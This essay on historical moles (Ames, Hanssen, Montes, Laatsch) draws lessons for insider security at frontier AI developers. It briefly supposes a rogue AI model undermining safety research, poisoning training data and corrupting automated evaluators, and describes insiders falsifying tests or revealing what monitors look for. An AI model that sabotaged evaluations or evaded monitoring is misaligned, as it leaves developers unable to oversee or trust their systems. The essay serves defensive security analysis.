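# Spies in security posts: what Ames, Hanssen and Montes imply for frontier AI developers

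## The three spies, their posts, and what an AI developer has to protect

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. A mole is an insider who secretly works for a hostile intelligence service over a long period. Aldrich Ames of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Robert Hanssen of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) were moles inside the United States government during the last years of the Cold War and the decade after it. Ames and Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow while working in counterintelligence, the work of finding and defeating hostile spying, including by colleagues. Montes worked as an analyst and gave secrets to Cuba.

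Companies that build advanced AI now face insider threats too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes foreign states recruiting staff at American AI firms and impostors taking remote IT jobs under stolen identities. Employees who grant access, read the logs or run the safety tests at AI firms are in a position somewhat like that of Ames and Hanssen.

### Aldrich Ames

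Ames spent 31 years at the CIA, most of them in the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs foreign sources. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in September 1983, after tours in Ankara, New York and Mexico City. There he reviewed whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had discovered any of them. In 1984 the directorate's own counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreign national. The head of the directorate accepted the recommendation, but the committee found no record that anyone acted on it.

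On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope with a request for $50,000. He spied for almost nine years, through a posting to Rome (1986 to 1989), most of a year in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center (1990 to 1991) and a last job in its Counternarcotics Center. FBI agents arrested him on 21 February 1994. He pleaded guilty that April and received a life sentence.

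Ames spied for money. A divorce had left him with debts that he feared would bankrupt him, and he first thought of approaching the KGB as a con he would run once. The committee estimated that he received about $2.5 million. In return, he gave Moscow information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, against take-home pay of $336,164. He died in a Maryland prison on 5 January 2026, aged 84, as the Associated Press reported in *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026).

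### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and was two months from mandatory retirement when his colleagues arrested him. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), divided his spying into three periods. In November 1979, eight months after he moved to counterintelligence work in New York, he began spying for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He stopped in the spring of 1981 after his wife caught him reading one of its messages. In October 1985 he volunteered to the KGB, and he spied for it until December 1991. He resumed spying in 1999 and continued until his arrest on 18 February 2001. He pleaded guilty that July, received a life sentence in May 2002, and died in prison in 2023.

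Hanssen had his greatest access in the Soviet Analytical Unit at FBI headquarters, where he worked from August 1983 to September 1985 and again from August 1987 to June 1990. The unit supported investigations of the Soviet services, which gave him access to the bureau's most sensitive human sources and technical operations. From January 1992 to April 1994 he headed a unit concerned with economic espionage, and did it badly. He then spent six years, from February 1995, as the FBI's representative at the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions. This was also a security post on paper. FBI agent Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* described Hanssen as head of an interagency counterintelligence group there. The inspector general found that the job took a few hours a day and that nobody supervised it.

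According to Pluta, the KGB and its Russian successor paid Hanssen over $600,000 in cash and diamonds. His handlers also told him that they held at least $800,000 for him in a Moscow bank. Money explains Hanssen's spying less well than it explains Ames's. The inspector general also cited low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with espionage, and a conviction that he could get away with it. Hanssen's disclosures contributed to the execution of at least three human sources. Ames had already exposed two of them, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, four months before Hanssen named them.

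### Ana Montes

Montes never held a security post, so her case shows what a spy can do with trust and wide reading alone. She entered government in 1979 as a clerk typist and then became a paralegal at the Department of Justice, where she helped decide which records the department could release to the public. That was the closest she came to a security job. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) traced her recruitment to a dinner with a Cuban intelligence official in New York in December 1984.

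Montes joined the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, in September 1985. She covered El Salvador, then Nicaragua, then Cuba. The inspector general dated her move to Cuba to February 1993, but FBI agent Stephen McCoy's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants* gave the year as 1992. She was the agency's leading Cuba analyst when FBI agents arrested her at work on 21 September 2001. She received a 25-year sentence in October 2002 and left prison in January 2023.

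Montes spied out of conviction. She thought American policy in Nicaragua was immoral and later feared an invasion of Cuba, and she said she would have refused pay. According to CBS News (2023), she memorised secrets by day and typed them up at night. She told the Cubans that she would not look for material outside her own field, but even within it she gave away the identities of undercover American officers.

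Montes spied for more than 16 years, compared with nine for Ames and six for the longest of Hanssen's three periods, so a mole can last a long time without a security post. It is harder to tell what such a post adds, because Montes differed from the two men in nearly everything else, including her employer, the foreign service she spied for, her motive and the care she took. The comparison is also limited to spies whom the FBI caught. One defence counterintelligence official told the inspector general that they caught Montes only "because we got lucky", and nobody knows what posts undiscovered spies held.

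### The security function

An organisation's security function is the staff and systems that grant access, watch for misuse, test defences and investigate breaches. The agencies in these cases divided these four jobs among several offices.

At the DIA, the Personnel Security Division granted access. In February 1986 it admitted Montes to compartments, which are bodies of secrets open only to a named list of people, about four months before investigators finished checking her background. The FBI's monitoring depended on a computer system that could keep an audit log, a record of who did what, but officials reviewed the log only after somebody had made an allegation. In late 1985 the CIA ran probes to test whether the KGB had got into its communications with the field, and saw no reaction. Ames's daily work was close to investigating, since his branch had to judge whether the other side had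 discovered a given agent.

Ames and Hanssen held security posts in the broad sense that, when sources began to disappear, they worked alongside the people who would have to explain why. Most of their own counterintelligence work targeted the Soviet services, and neither man decided which of his colleagues deserved a clearance.

### What a frontier AI developer guards

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Much of its spending on research and computing goes into producing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has the computers to run them can use the model independently of the developer.

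The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains why thieves would want a model's weights. Models with closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself, are on average more capable than models with published weights, and their weights attract everyone from amateur hackers to states. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards and would have no reputation or legal standing to lose by doing so. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

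A developer also has to protect its training methods, which include the designs, software and know-how that let it produce the next model as well as the present one. *AI Security Priorities* cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for advanced training. Methods are easier to take than weights, because Montes could have memorised a training recipe but no one can memorise billions of numbers.

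The developer also has to protect its oversight systems, meaning the tests, monitors, logs and reviews that show it what its models and staff do. A test may measure whether a new model can help build a weapon. A monitor may flag a model that tries to bypass a restriction, or an employee who copies an unusually large file. Some details of these systems are worth keeping secret, but accuracy matters more, because managers rely on the results when they decide whether to release a model or trust a colleague.

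### Theft and tampering

An insider can steal a secret by copying it, or tamper with something the owner continues to rely on, such as training data, a test, a monitor or a log. Theft does its damage wherever the copy goes, and the victim may be able to see that damage. By the end of 1985, CIA officers knew that something was badly wrong, because the KGB was arresting their sources. Tampering does its damage inside the organization, and the insider may have altered the test, monitor or log that should have revealed it. For example, an engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities could drop the cases in which it did something alarming. Nothing would leave the building, and managers would approve the model because the results looked clean.

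Recent work on AI treats both theft and sabotage as insider threats. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists the unauthorised copying of weights as one danger. It also describes how a rogue employee or a rogue model could undermine safety research, poison the data and evaluations used for the next generation of models, or corrupt the automated evaluators that help to train them. Under *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights can likewise count as a "critical safety incident", as can their exfiltration (removal by copying). That clause concerns weights, however, and a person can falsify a test result without touching them.

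The evidence of theft is stronger than the evidence of sabotage, because the Google case ended in a conviction. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, describes an intern who allegedly disrupted a model's training by manipulating code. The allegation comes from a Chinese news outlet by way of Reuters, and the report acknowledges that little is known about it. The report still takes it as a sign that even a junior employee could do substantial harm. That is a fair conclusion about opportunity, but the case is little evidence of how often employees sabotage models.

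The older cases do not fill the gap, because Ames, Hanssen and Montes mainly stole information. Montes could have tried to distort the Pentagon's view of Cuba, but according to the inspector general's account, she was careful to write only what the available intelligence supported.

In one respect, though, the theft also disabled a check. Ames admitted that he exposed KGB officers working for the Americans partly because they were the people best placed to report him. Pluta made the same charge about three sources whom Hanssen betrayed. Those sources were secrets that could be sold, but the CIA or FBI might also have learned from them that it had a mole. Similarly, an employee of an AI developer could tell an outsider exactly what the company's monitors look for. The monitors would keep running, but the outsider would know how to avoid them.

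### How a security post might help a spy

A security post may give a spy four advantages. The first is wide access. Ames's branch could see into every CIA operation that involved Soviet intelligence officers, and in June 1985 he used that access to hand over documents identifying more than ten sources. The second is knowledge of the checks, including which ones nobody carries out. The third is an innocent explanation for odd behaviour. Colin Thompson (2026) recalls in *Aldrich Ames and Me* that Ames, in the office next door, sat behind stacks of old files on recruited Russians, which raised no suspicion because he had authority to read them. The fourth is a view of the investigation, which Hanssen sought by searching FBI records for his own name.

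Montes had wide access only within her subject, and her job as an analyst did not officially give her any of the other three advantages. Weak internal security is a simpler explanation for how long Ames and Hanssen went undetected. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Hanssen escaped detection because the FBI's internal security was deeply flawed, and such flaws would have helped a disloyal employee in almost any post. An AI developer should worry most about its security staff if the four advantages caused most of the harm, and about everyone with a login if slack supervision did.

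## Why security work gathers secrets in a few hands

Of the four advantages, wide access is the easiest to trace, because official investigators worked out what each spy could read in each job. Organisations that keep secrets limit the harm one traitor can do by dividing up what they know. Under the rule of need to know, people see only the secrets their work requires, and the most sensitive material is kept in separate compartments. This protection works only if few people have access to many compartments. But somebody has to check whether the secrets are safe, and that person's need to know covers every compartment they check.

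### What a reviewer has to read

Suppose the CIA asks an officer to review whether a source inside Soviet military intelligence is genuine. The source might be a double agent, who pretends to serve one side while the other controls him, or he might have been genuine until the KGB found him out. The reviewer needs full details rather than a summary, including the source's name and job to judge what he could plausibly know, his reports to compare with what the CIA has learned elsewhere, and the record of his meetings to look for signs that someone was watching. Much of the information used for comparison came from other sources, so the reviewer needs their files too. The reviewer can therefore betray more people than an officer who runs a single source.

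Reviewing each file in isolation would protect the files better, but reviewers would miss patterns across cases. After the CIA's Soviet sources began to vanish in 1985, a senior official reviewed the lost cases and concluded that problems within each case could explain its loss. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA's inspector general later noted that the rate of losses pointed to more than coincidence. The official had explained the losses one by one despite seeing all the cases. A reviewer who saw only one file could not have noticed the pattern.

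Ames's branch did this kind of review. His post gave him access to the CIA's plans against the KGB and the GRU and to the cases of individual sources. It also taught him which sources the CIA believed, which no single file recorded. He used that knowledge when he first approached the KGB, in April 1985. His note described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA and whom the CIA judged to be under KGB control. Ames considered this "essentially valueless information", because he would only be telling the KGB about its own people. He later told the KGB about the CIA's judgments too, so Moscow learned that those deceptions had failed.

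On 13 June 1985, Ames gave away the real sources. He met Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet embassy official who served as go-between, and handed over five to seven pounds of message traffic that he had wrapped in plastic bags and carried out of CIA headquarters. By Ames's account, the KGB had not asked for the documents or promised more money for them. The documents identified more than ten top-level CIA and FBI sources. CIA officials told the committee that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive documents to the KGB at a single meeting.

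Edward Lee Howard, who also betrayed the CIA in 1985, had narrower access than Ames, whose job covered Soviet intelligence officers all over the world. The CIA hired Howard in 1981 and, to prepare him for a first posting to Moscow, briefed him on certain operations there, including details that identified several sources. It dismissed him in 1983, and he is believed to have met the KGB in January and May 1985. The CIA lost more than 20 operations in this period, and Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half of them. He had known nothing about three of the most important sources, whom the Soviets arrested in 1985 and later executed. Besides his narrower access, the age of his knowledge, which was two years old by then, limited what he could sell.

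In January 1986 the CIA's Soviet division sharply reduced the number of employees who could see new cases and restricted messages from the field to the few people working on each operation. The new cases seemed to survive. Narrower access may have kept the names from Ames, but the KGB also had a reason to hold back from further arrests. Ames's handlers told him they regretted the earlier wave of arrests because it had put him in danger.

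### Hanssen's desk jobs

Hanssen got much of his access through administrative and analytical work. In New York his superiors put him in charge of the office's counterintelligence database, which the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General believed placed him at the centre of the information flow. In the early 1980s he moved to the Budget Unit at headquarters, which prepared the material justifying the FBI's budget requests to Congress. Justifying money for a secret programme requires knowing what it does, so Hanssen received sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division. He also worked closely with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, on jointly funded projects.

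Few people would call a budget officer a security officer, but both have broad access because they have to compare things that other staff see separately. Hanssen had broad access for the same reason as an inspector's aide from 1990, when he travelled to field offices to help rate their performance. He gave inspection reports to the KGB, along with documents he took from the offices he was inspecting.

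The Soviet Analytical Unit gave Hanssen the most access. He told the inspector general that he found the supervisor's job there "overwhelmingly attractive" because it gave him such broad access. By the time he took that job in 1987, he had already sold much of what he had learned during his first tour in the unit. Moving him to another post after that tour did not protect the secrets he had learned, because he volunteered to the KGB a month after leaving.

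Soon after his return in 1987, Hanssen disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. His colleagues concluded that they could not trust him with the most sensitive material and tried informally to restrict his access. Somebody reported the breach to a supervisor, but the FBI neither documented it nor took formal action, and his access stayed largely the same. Colleagues cannot easily keep someone from files that his post entitles him to read.

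Other parts of Hanssen's career count against blaming his security posts for how much he could read. Before he joined a counterintelligence squad in New York, he spent hours in the office's closed file room, reading Soviet espionage files that had nothing to do with his work on a criminal squad. Nobody restricted or monitored the room, and he identified some of the FBI's most significant Soviet sources there. Two decades later, in an undemanding job at the State Department, he had a computer connected to the FBI's Automated Case Support system, which let him open thousands of classified documents he had no need to see. Most of what he gave Moscow after 1999 came from that system. In both places, he could read widely because the FBI had failed to enforce its own limits on who could see what.

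### What Montes could read

Montes's first government job shows how little a spy can learn in an office that enforces need to know. At the Department of Justice she could read a classified document only when her duties required it, and what she saw was narrow and historical. She did hear officials from the FBI, CIA and NSA argue over whether to release particular secrets. But after the Cubans recruited her, she realised she would need a different job to obtain current intelligence on Nicaragua, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

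At the DIA, Montes read material on the subject she covered. She had access to operational plans, the people who collected intelligence and the agency's decision makers. She could also search classified computer systems, but she kept to topics she could explain because she believed the DIA could trace her searches. In February 1996, after Cuban fighter jets shot down two aircraft belonging to an exile group, the Pentagon called her in, and she supported the Joint Staff for about two weeks.

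Montes's access also grew as she became more senior. In 1997 she entered a programme connected with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Between 1999 and 2001 she was cleared into several special access programmes, which have tighter entry rules than ordinary top secret material. Censors removed the programmes' names from the published review, so outsiders cannot judge how far the programmes reached beyond Cuba. The Pentagon had no central register of who had entered such programmes, so the inspector general had to compile a list of her accesses from several sources and warned that it might be incomplete. The review recommended that the Pentagon finish building a register.

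Montes had access to many compartments but was not a reviewer. She could tell Havana much of what the US government knew about Cuba, but her duties gave her no reason to open files on the CIA's sources in Moscow. She also chose to keep to her own subject, and another spy in her job might have looked further.

### A worked example

A made-up agency makes it easier to see how much a few wide-access posts add to the risk. It has twenty compartments with ten members each, and nobody belongs to two, so there are 200 members. Five reviewers can see all twenty compartments, which brings the staff to 205. Everyone has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, and a disloyal person gives away everything within reach. A person's expected exposure is the chance of disloyalty multiplied by the number of compartments that the person can see:

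- Members: 200 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.2 compartments
- Reviewers: 5 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.1 compartments

The total is 0.3 compartments. (This counts a compartment twice if two people betray it, which rarely happens at these odds.) Reviewers make up 2.4% of the staff but account for a third of the exposure. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the reviewers' share would be the same at any other rate that applied equally to everyone.

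The chance of losing everything changes far more. Without reviewers, the agency would lose all twenty compartments only if each contained at least one traitor, which has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of happening if people turn independently. With five reviewers, a single traitor among them is enough to lose all twenty, and the chance of that is about 1 in 200.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

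| Assumption | Reviewers' exposure | Total exposure | Reviewers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Better vetting halves the reviewers' chance of disloyalty | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The post attracts spies, so a reviewer's chance is 1 in 200 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 71% |
| A partner agency adds five more reviewers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Each reviewer sees only four compartments | 0.02 | 0.22 | 9% |
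| Nobody enforces the compartments | 0.10 | 4.10 | 2.4% |

Vetting alone cannot easily make up for wide access. A reviewer's chance of turning would have to be 1 in 20,000, one-twentieth of an ordinary member's, for the two to pose the same risk. Giving each reviewer access to fewer compartments works better in theory, but then nobody can see a pattern that runs across all of them.

The case of Motorin and Martynov, the KGB officers whom both Ames and Hanssen exposed, resembles that of the partner agency in the table. A counterintelligence branch at the CIA and an analytical unit at the FBI both had their names, and each office contained a traitor, so protecting the names at only one agency would not have saved the two men.

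Enforcing the compartments matters most. When everyone can read everything, total exposure rises almost fourteenfold, and reviewers are no more dangerous than anyone else. The FBI's open file room and its computer system were closer to this case than to the original example. An organisation with lax controls should therefore fix them before it worries about its reviewers, because reviewers' posts become the main weakness only once the compartments are enforced. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that keeps its projects separate but lets a few staff monitor them all.

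Together, analysts like Montes can pose a similar risk. If the agency also employed 25 analysts who each saw four compartments, they would contribute another 0.1, as much as the five reviewers. But the example leaves out the value of each secret. One compartment might name a living source and another might hold an old budget, and a counterintelligence reviewer is likely to see more of the first kind.

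### Who wants such a post

The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to be disloyal. This understates the risk from reviewers if foreign services target their posts, or if people inclined to spy seek out those posts.

The KGB targeted such posts, according to documents that the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky brought out and later published. Thomas Powers, who has written a book about the CIA, quotes one of them in The Moscow Times' *The Spy Plot Thickens*. At a meeting in Moscow in January 1984, leading KGB officials called "agent penetration of the other side's intelligence and counterintelligence agencies" the chief means of protecting their own operations. A spy in such an agency can tell his handlers which of their officers are working for the enemy, as Ames did.

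Powers uses the doctrine to explain how much the KGB paid its spies. In the 1970s it paid a former CIA officer $3,000 for the technical manual of the KH-11 spy satellite, whereas Ames received about $2.5 million. But the two men differed in more than their posts. Ames supplied secrets for almost nine years, and he began after a senior KGB official told field officers in November 1983 to use money more boldly. Ames and Hanssen both volunteered, so the doctrine is a better explanation of why Moscow valued them than of how they came to spy for it.

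Hanssen sought counterintelligence work from his first FBI posting, in Gary, Indiana, which had little of it. He then asked for a transfer to New York, and within six months of arriving he arranged a move to a Soviet counterintelligence squad. He may not have intended to spy at that stage. He had been fascinated by espionage all his life and would have wanted the job anyway, as would many loyal agents. His second tour in the Soviet Analytical Unit is better evidence of a spy's interest in such work, because by 1987 he was an active spy and valued the job for what he could read there.

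Montes looked for access too. While applying to the DIA in 1985, she also applied to a security agency, the Naval Investigative Service, which rejected her, according to the inspector general. She always denied that the Cubans had steered her towards the DIA, but in plea negotiations her own lawyer offered an account in which they had told her to apply there and helped with the form.

A recruiter might value a post in staff vetting even more, because vetting files record employees' debts, family troubles and foreign ties, which is much of what a hostile service would want to know before approaching someone. Carsten Linke, an officer of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reportedly became its head of staff vetting in 2022. Prosecutors allege that in September and October of that year he printed or photographed top-secret material, and that an accomplice, Arthur E., carried it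 to Moscow. Russian intelligence allegedly sent back specific questions, which the two men answered, and paid Linke €450,000 and E. at least €400,000.

Their trial opened in Berlin on 13 December 2023, and the news site Nordot reported in 2024 that the BND officer was still before the court. The charges centre on nine documents. Prosecutors said the leak had done particularly serious harm to national security, while the BND's president, Bruno Kahl, called it "very manageable" and of little use to Russia, as the broadcaster DW reported. Kahl had a reason to play down his own agency's failure. The case is weak evidence that spies seek out vetting jobs, because the alleged purpose was to collect technical data and the charges DW described did not include the theft of vetting files. But it suggests that an agency can put a man in charge of checking his colleagues in the same year that, if the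 prosecutors are right, he leaked its secrets.

### The transfer that never happened

Ames joined the counterintelligence branch because a former colleague asked for him, not because he schemed to get there. The colleague, who had known him in New York during his better years and was by then a supervisor in the Soviet division, made the informal request in April 1983. Ames's superiors in Mexico City raised no objection, even though his work there had been poor and one of them had recommended an assessment for alcohol abuse. The Soviet division did not know about the drinking when it took him into what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the most sensitive element of the directorate.

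The CIA then had a chance to move him. On 17 April 1984 Ames told the agency that he intended to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian he had met in Mexico City while she was a paid CIA source. His notice triggered the checks that CIA policy required. Casas passed a polygraph test in August. By 5 November the Office of Security had finished a background investigation, which included interviews with five of her friends and associates and found nothing against her. The counterintelligence staff still recommended moving Ames out of the branch, and the head of the directorate approved, but the transfer apparently never took place.

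The recommendation was sound even though the people who made it did not suspect Ames of anything. They judged that his post needed a wider margin of safety than other posts, which is also the lesson of the worked example. But the recommendation was not carried out, and the committee gave no reason why. Ames's managers may have been reluctant to lose him, since they rated his performance as excellent.

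Ames said he first contemplated espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, so a prompt transfer could have moved him out of the branch before or soon after he had the idea. He would still have had his debts and remembered the sources whose files he had been reading for more than a year. He could still have sold their names, as Hanssen did a month after leaving the Soviet Analytical Unit. But in a less sensitive job he would have had far more trouble collecting several pounds of current message traffic in June 1985, and he would have had no reason to see the cases the CIA opened after he left the branch.

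## Knowing the checks, and having a job that explains odd behaviour

Ames carried the documents of 13 June 1985 out the door of CIA headquarters. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he knew that the agency no longer examined the packages its employees took out. In Rome, he also routinely left the office with shopping bags full of classified papers. He deposited the KGB's cash in his local bank accounts in amounts under $10,000 so that the banks would not have to report it.

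Neither trick depended on his work in the counterintelligence branch. Anyone who carried a bag out of the building could learn that the guards did not look inside, and anyone can look up a banking rule. The advantage of a security post is easier to see in spies who knew something about the checks that most of their colleagues did not.

### Hanssen's searches for himself

Hanssen is a partial example. While working at the State Department, he searched the FBI's Automated Case Support system for his own name and home address. He also searched for his drop sites, where he and his handlers hid packages for each other, and his signal sites, where they left marks about an exchange. An investigation of him would probably have produced a document containing one of these, so he took an empty result as a sign that he was safe.

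Hanssen repeatedly searched for his own address and drop sites. Justice Department regulations required an audit function that could record such searches, but nobody read the audit log without a prior allegation. The department's Office of the Inspector General thought Hanssen would have struggled to invent an innocent reason for the searches, and concluded that an audit would have marked him as someone worth investigating.

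Hanssen ran thousands of improper searches without fear of an audit, but the weak auditing he relied on was hardly privileged knowledge either. The system's flaws had been apparent since the FBI introduced it in 1995, and many people at the bureau worried about its security. Hanssen was unusually good with computers and unusually willing to take risks.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch's knowledge of the checks did come from his job. He worked at the DIA, Montes's old agency, in the Insider Threat Division, which monitors the agency's systems for signs of spying and leaking. Bastille's *DIA Insider Threat Analyst Arrested for Classified Information Leak Attempt* (2025) quotes the FBI affidavit on his duties, which included "enabling user activity monitoring on individuals with access to DIA systems", including some under investigation, and helping outside partners such as law enforcement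 use insider threat tools. User activity monitoring records what people do on their work computers, such as which files they open, print or copy.

Published accounts disagree about when he joined the division. SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt* put him there from 2019, while ThreatCluster's *DIA IT Specialist Pleads Guilty to Espionage Charges* (2026) gave March 2025. Both dates probably belong to other events. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* gave 2019 as the year he joined the DIA and March 2025 as the month the FBI received a tip about him, but gave no date for his move to the division. Mallin (2025), in *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information*, used court documents to date his hiring to August 2019 and described the division as his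 most recent post, which suggests that he moved there later. The specialist could describe the monitoring in detail, so it is unlikely that he had only just arrived.

In March 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government offering classified information, because he did not "agree or align with the values of this administration". He attached photographs of two government identity cards, with his name and picture blacked out, as proof of who he was. The court papers do not name the country, but ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identified it as Germany. The recipient contacted the United States.

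The FBI had little trouble identifying Laatsch as the author of the email. *Spy-catcher saw "stupid" tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025) lists his mistakes, drawing on the affidavit. He had left other details legible on one of the cards. On the day he opened the anonymous email account, it received a message from a second account he had registered with his full name, date of birth and phone number. He had logged in to both from his home internet connection.

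An FBI agent posing as an official of the foreign government then wrote to Laatsch, who began copying documents from his screen by hand. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, surveillance footage showed him tearing pages from a notepad, folding them and stuffing them into his socks. He hid other notes at the bottom of his lunch box. Software that tracks printing and file transfers would have recorded only an employee reading documents.

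Laatsch typed up nine documents and left them on a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia, on 1 May. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*, eight of the nine contained top secret information. In a note on the drive, he complained that many of the documents had taken 40 to 60 minutes to copy and filled two notebook pages each. At that rate, he had spent six to nine hours producing about 18 pages. By comparison, Ames's single delivery in June 1985 weighed at least as much as 500 sheets of office paper. Laatsch knew how to get round the computer monitoring, but it still kept him from taking most of what he might have taken.

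On 8 May he asked for citizenship in return. Two days later he wrote to the agent that it would be hard for anyone to open a case on him without his knowledge, because they would first have to change his permissions to stop him from seeing it, and he would notice. He said others made "stupid mistakes" when colleagues opened cases on them, but that these "should not be too difficult for me to avoid". He also told the agent in detail how the DIA and other agencies monitored their staff, including the programs they used.

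By then the FBI had been investigating him for at least five weeks. He was watching for a case inside the DIA, but the FBI was running this one. DIA cameras had filmed him at his desk, where he tried to hide the notebook when co-workers walked by. It is unclear whether he knew about the cameras, or whether somebody had put them there to watch him.

Laatsch copied more documents between 15 and 27 May. On 29 May he used a laptop at a picnic table to transfer more than 20 of them, and FBI agents arrested him. He pleaded not guilty in June 2025 but changed his plea to guilty on 26 August 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*). He has agreed to recommend a sentence of at least 11 years, and prosecutors have agreed to recommend no more than 18. The court will sentence him on 27 January 2027. The FBI controlled both deliveries, so no foreign government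 received the documents.

Bastille argued that Laatsch was right to be confident, because he copied secrets for days without triggering alerts. But Bastille sells equipment that detects hidden wireless devices, so it benefits when other kinds of monitoring fail. The FBI was also already watching Laatsch during the copying, and the case doesn't show whether the DIA would have noticed him without the tip. The case is better evidence that a person who helps run the monitoring can pick a method it covers badly. But his knowledge was narrow. He understood the DIA's computers but was careless with his own email, and he could not control what a foreign government did with his offer.

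### How much a spy gains by knowing the checks

Suppose an agency has four checks, say bag searches, log reviews, financial disclosure forms and polygraph tests, and each catches 30% of spies. If the checks work independently, a spy gets past all four with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, so together they catch 76%. A spy who can avoid three of them has only a 30% chance of being caught.

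The benefit grows with each check he avoids:

| Checks the spy can avoid | Chance that the rest catch him |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 0% |

Knowing about one weak check, as Ames knew about the bags, lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points, and most employees learn that much. For someone who already knows how to avoid two checks, learning to avoid a third lowers the risk by another 21 points. The people who have the chance to learn that much are mainly in the security function.

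A new check helps most against a spy who can avoid some of the existing ones, provided he does not know about it. A fifth check of the same quality raises the chance of catching an ordinary spy from 76% to 83%, but raises the chance of catching a spy who can avoid three of the first four from 30% to 51%. If he knows how to avoid the fifth check too, it adds nothing. When the foreign government passed on Laatsch's email, it acted as something like a fifth check that he did not know about.

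The 76% figure makes most organisations look more secure than they are, because real checks are not independent. If a log review and a background check both depend on the same manager to report what he notices, one lazy manager can cause both to fail.

The checks also have to work, and knowing about them makes a spy safer only when they do. In 25 years at the FBI, Hanssen never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form. Nobody reviewed his searches, and he walked out with numbered top secret documents with little fear that anyone would stop him.

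### Ames's lunches with a Soviet diplomat

A job can also protect a spy after somebody has noticed something. Regular private meetings with a Soviet official would normally have been about the worst thing colleagues could learn about a CIA officer in 1985, but Ames had permission for his. From March 1984, on top of his work in the counterintelligence branch, he helped a CIA field office look for potential sources among Soviet officials in Washington. He met them using a false name and job. His supervisor, the field office and the FBI had all approved. His first contact, when he went home to Moscow, suggested that Ames get in touch with Chuvakhin, who later became Ames's go-between with the KGB.

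When Ames arranged to see Chuvakhin in April 1985, the CIA believed he was assessing a possible source. Between May 1985 and July 1986, the FBI identified more than 14 lunch meetings between the two men. Ames used them to pass on secrets and collect cash, usually $20,000 to $50,000 at a time. To maintain his cover, he filed reports and discussed with CIA and FBI officials how the recruitment was going. A CIA official told the committee that Ames had to make the operation look good enough to continue, but not so good that colleagues examined it closely or wanted to take it over.

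By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing the reports. The FBI noticed and asked the CIA about them two or three times but assumed he was slow with his paperwork. Neither agency followed up. The field office did not monitor the meetings closely, and Ames's supervisor had approved them but had no authority over the operation.

In Rome, Ames used the same excuse for his meetings with Aleksey Khrenkov, a Soviet embassy official who was his go-between with the KGB. One of his subordinates suspected that he was not reporting all of these meetings. She searched the office database and confirmed it, but did not tell any senior manager.

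This is the clearest example in these cases of a spy's job making his behaviour seem innocent. The FBI saw the meetings and knew that reports were missing, but still accepted the innocent explanation. That explanation rested on Ames's work recruiting sources, which many CIA officers did. His counterintelligence post should have ruled it out. Senior managers in the Soviet division later said that they had not known about the meetings and would have disapproved of them because of that post. Ames was unusually dangerous because he had a recruiter's excuse for the meetings and, through his counterintelligence post, more secrets to sell than an ordinary recruiter.

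Ames's work helped him again in May 1986, when he blamed it for a suspicious reaction on a polygraph test and the examiner passed him. His job could not explain his wealth, so he let colleagues believe that his wife had inherited money in Colombia.

### Hanssen's computer excuses

Hanssen's excuses had less to do with his official duties. While he headed the economic espionage unit, he broke into the FBI's computer system and opened highly sensitive documents about Soviet counterintelligence on his colleagues' and supervisors' hard drives. He then grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, as if he had done it to reveal a flaw in the bureau's computer security, and nobody questioned what he had done.

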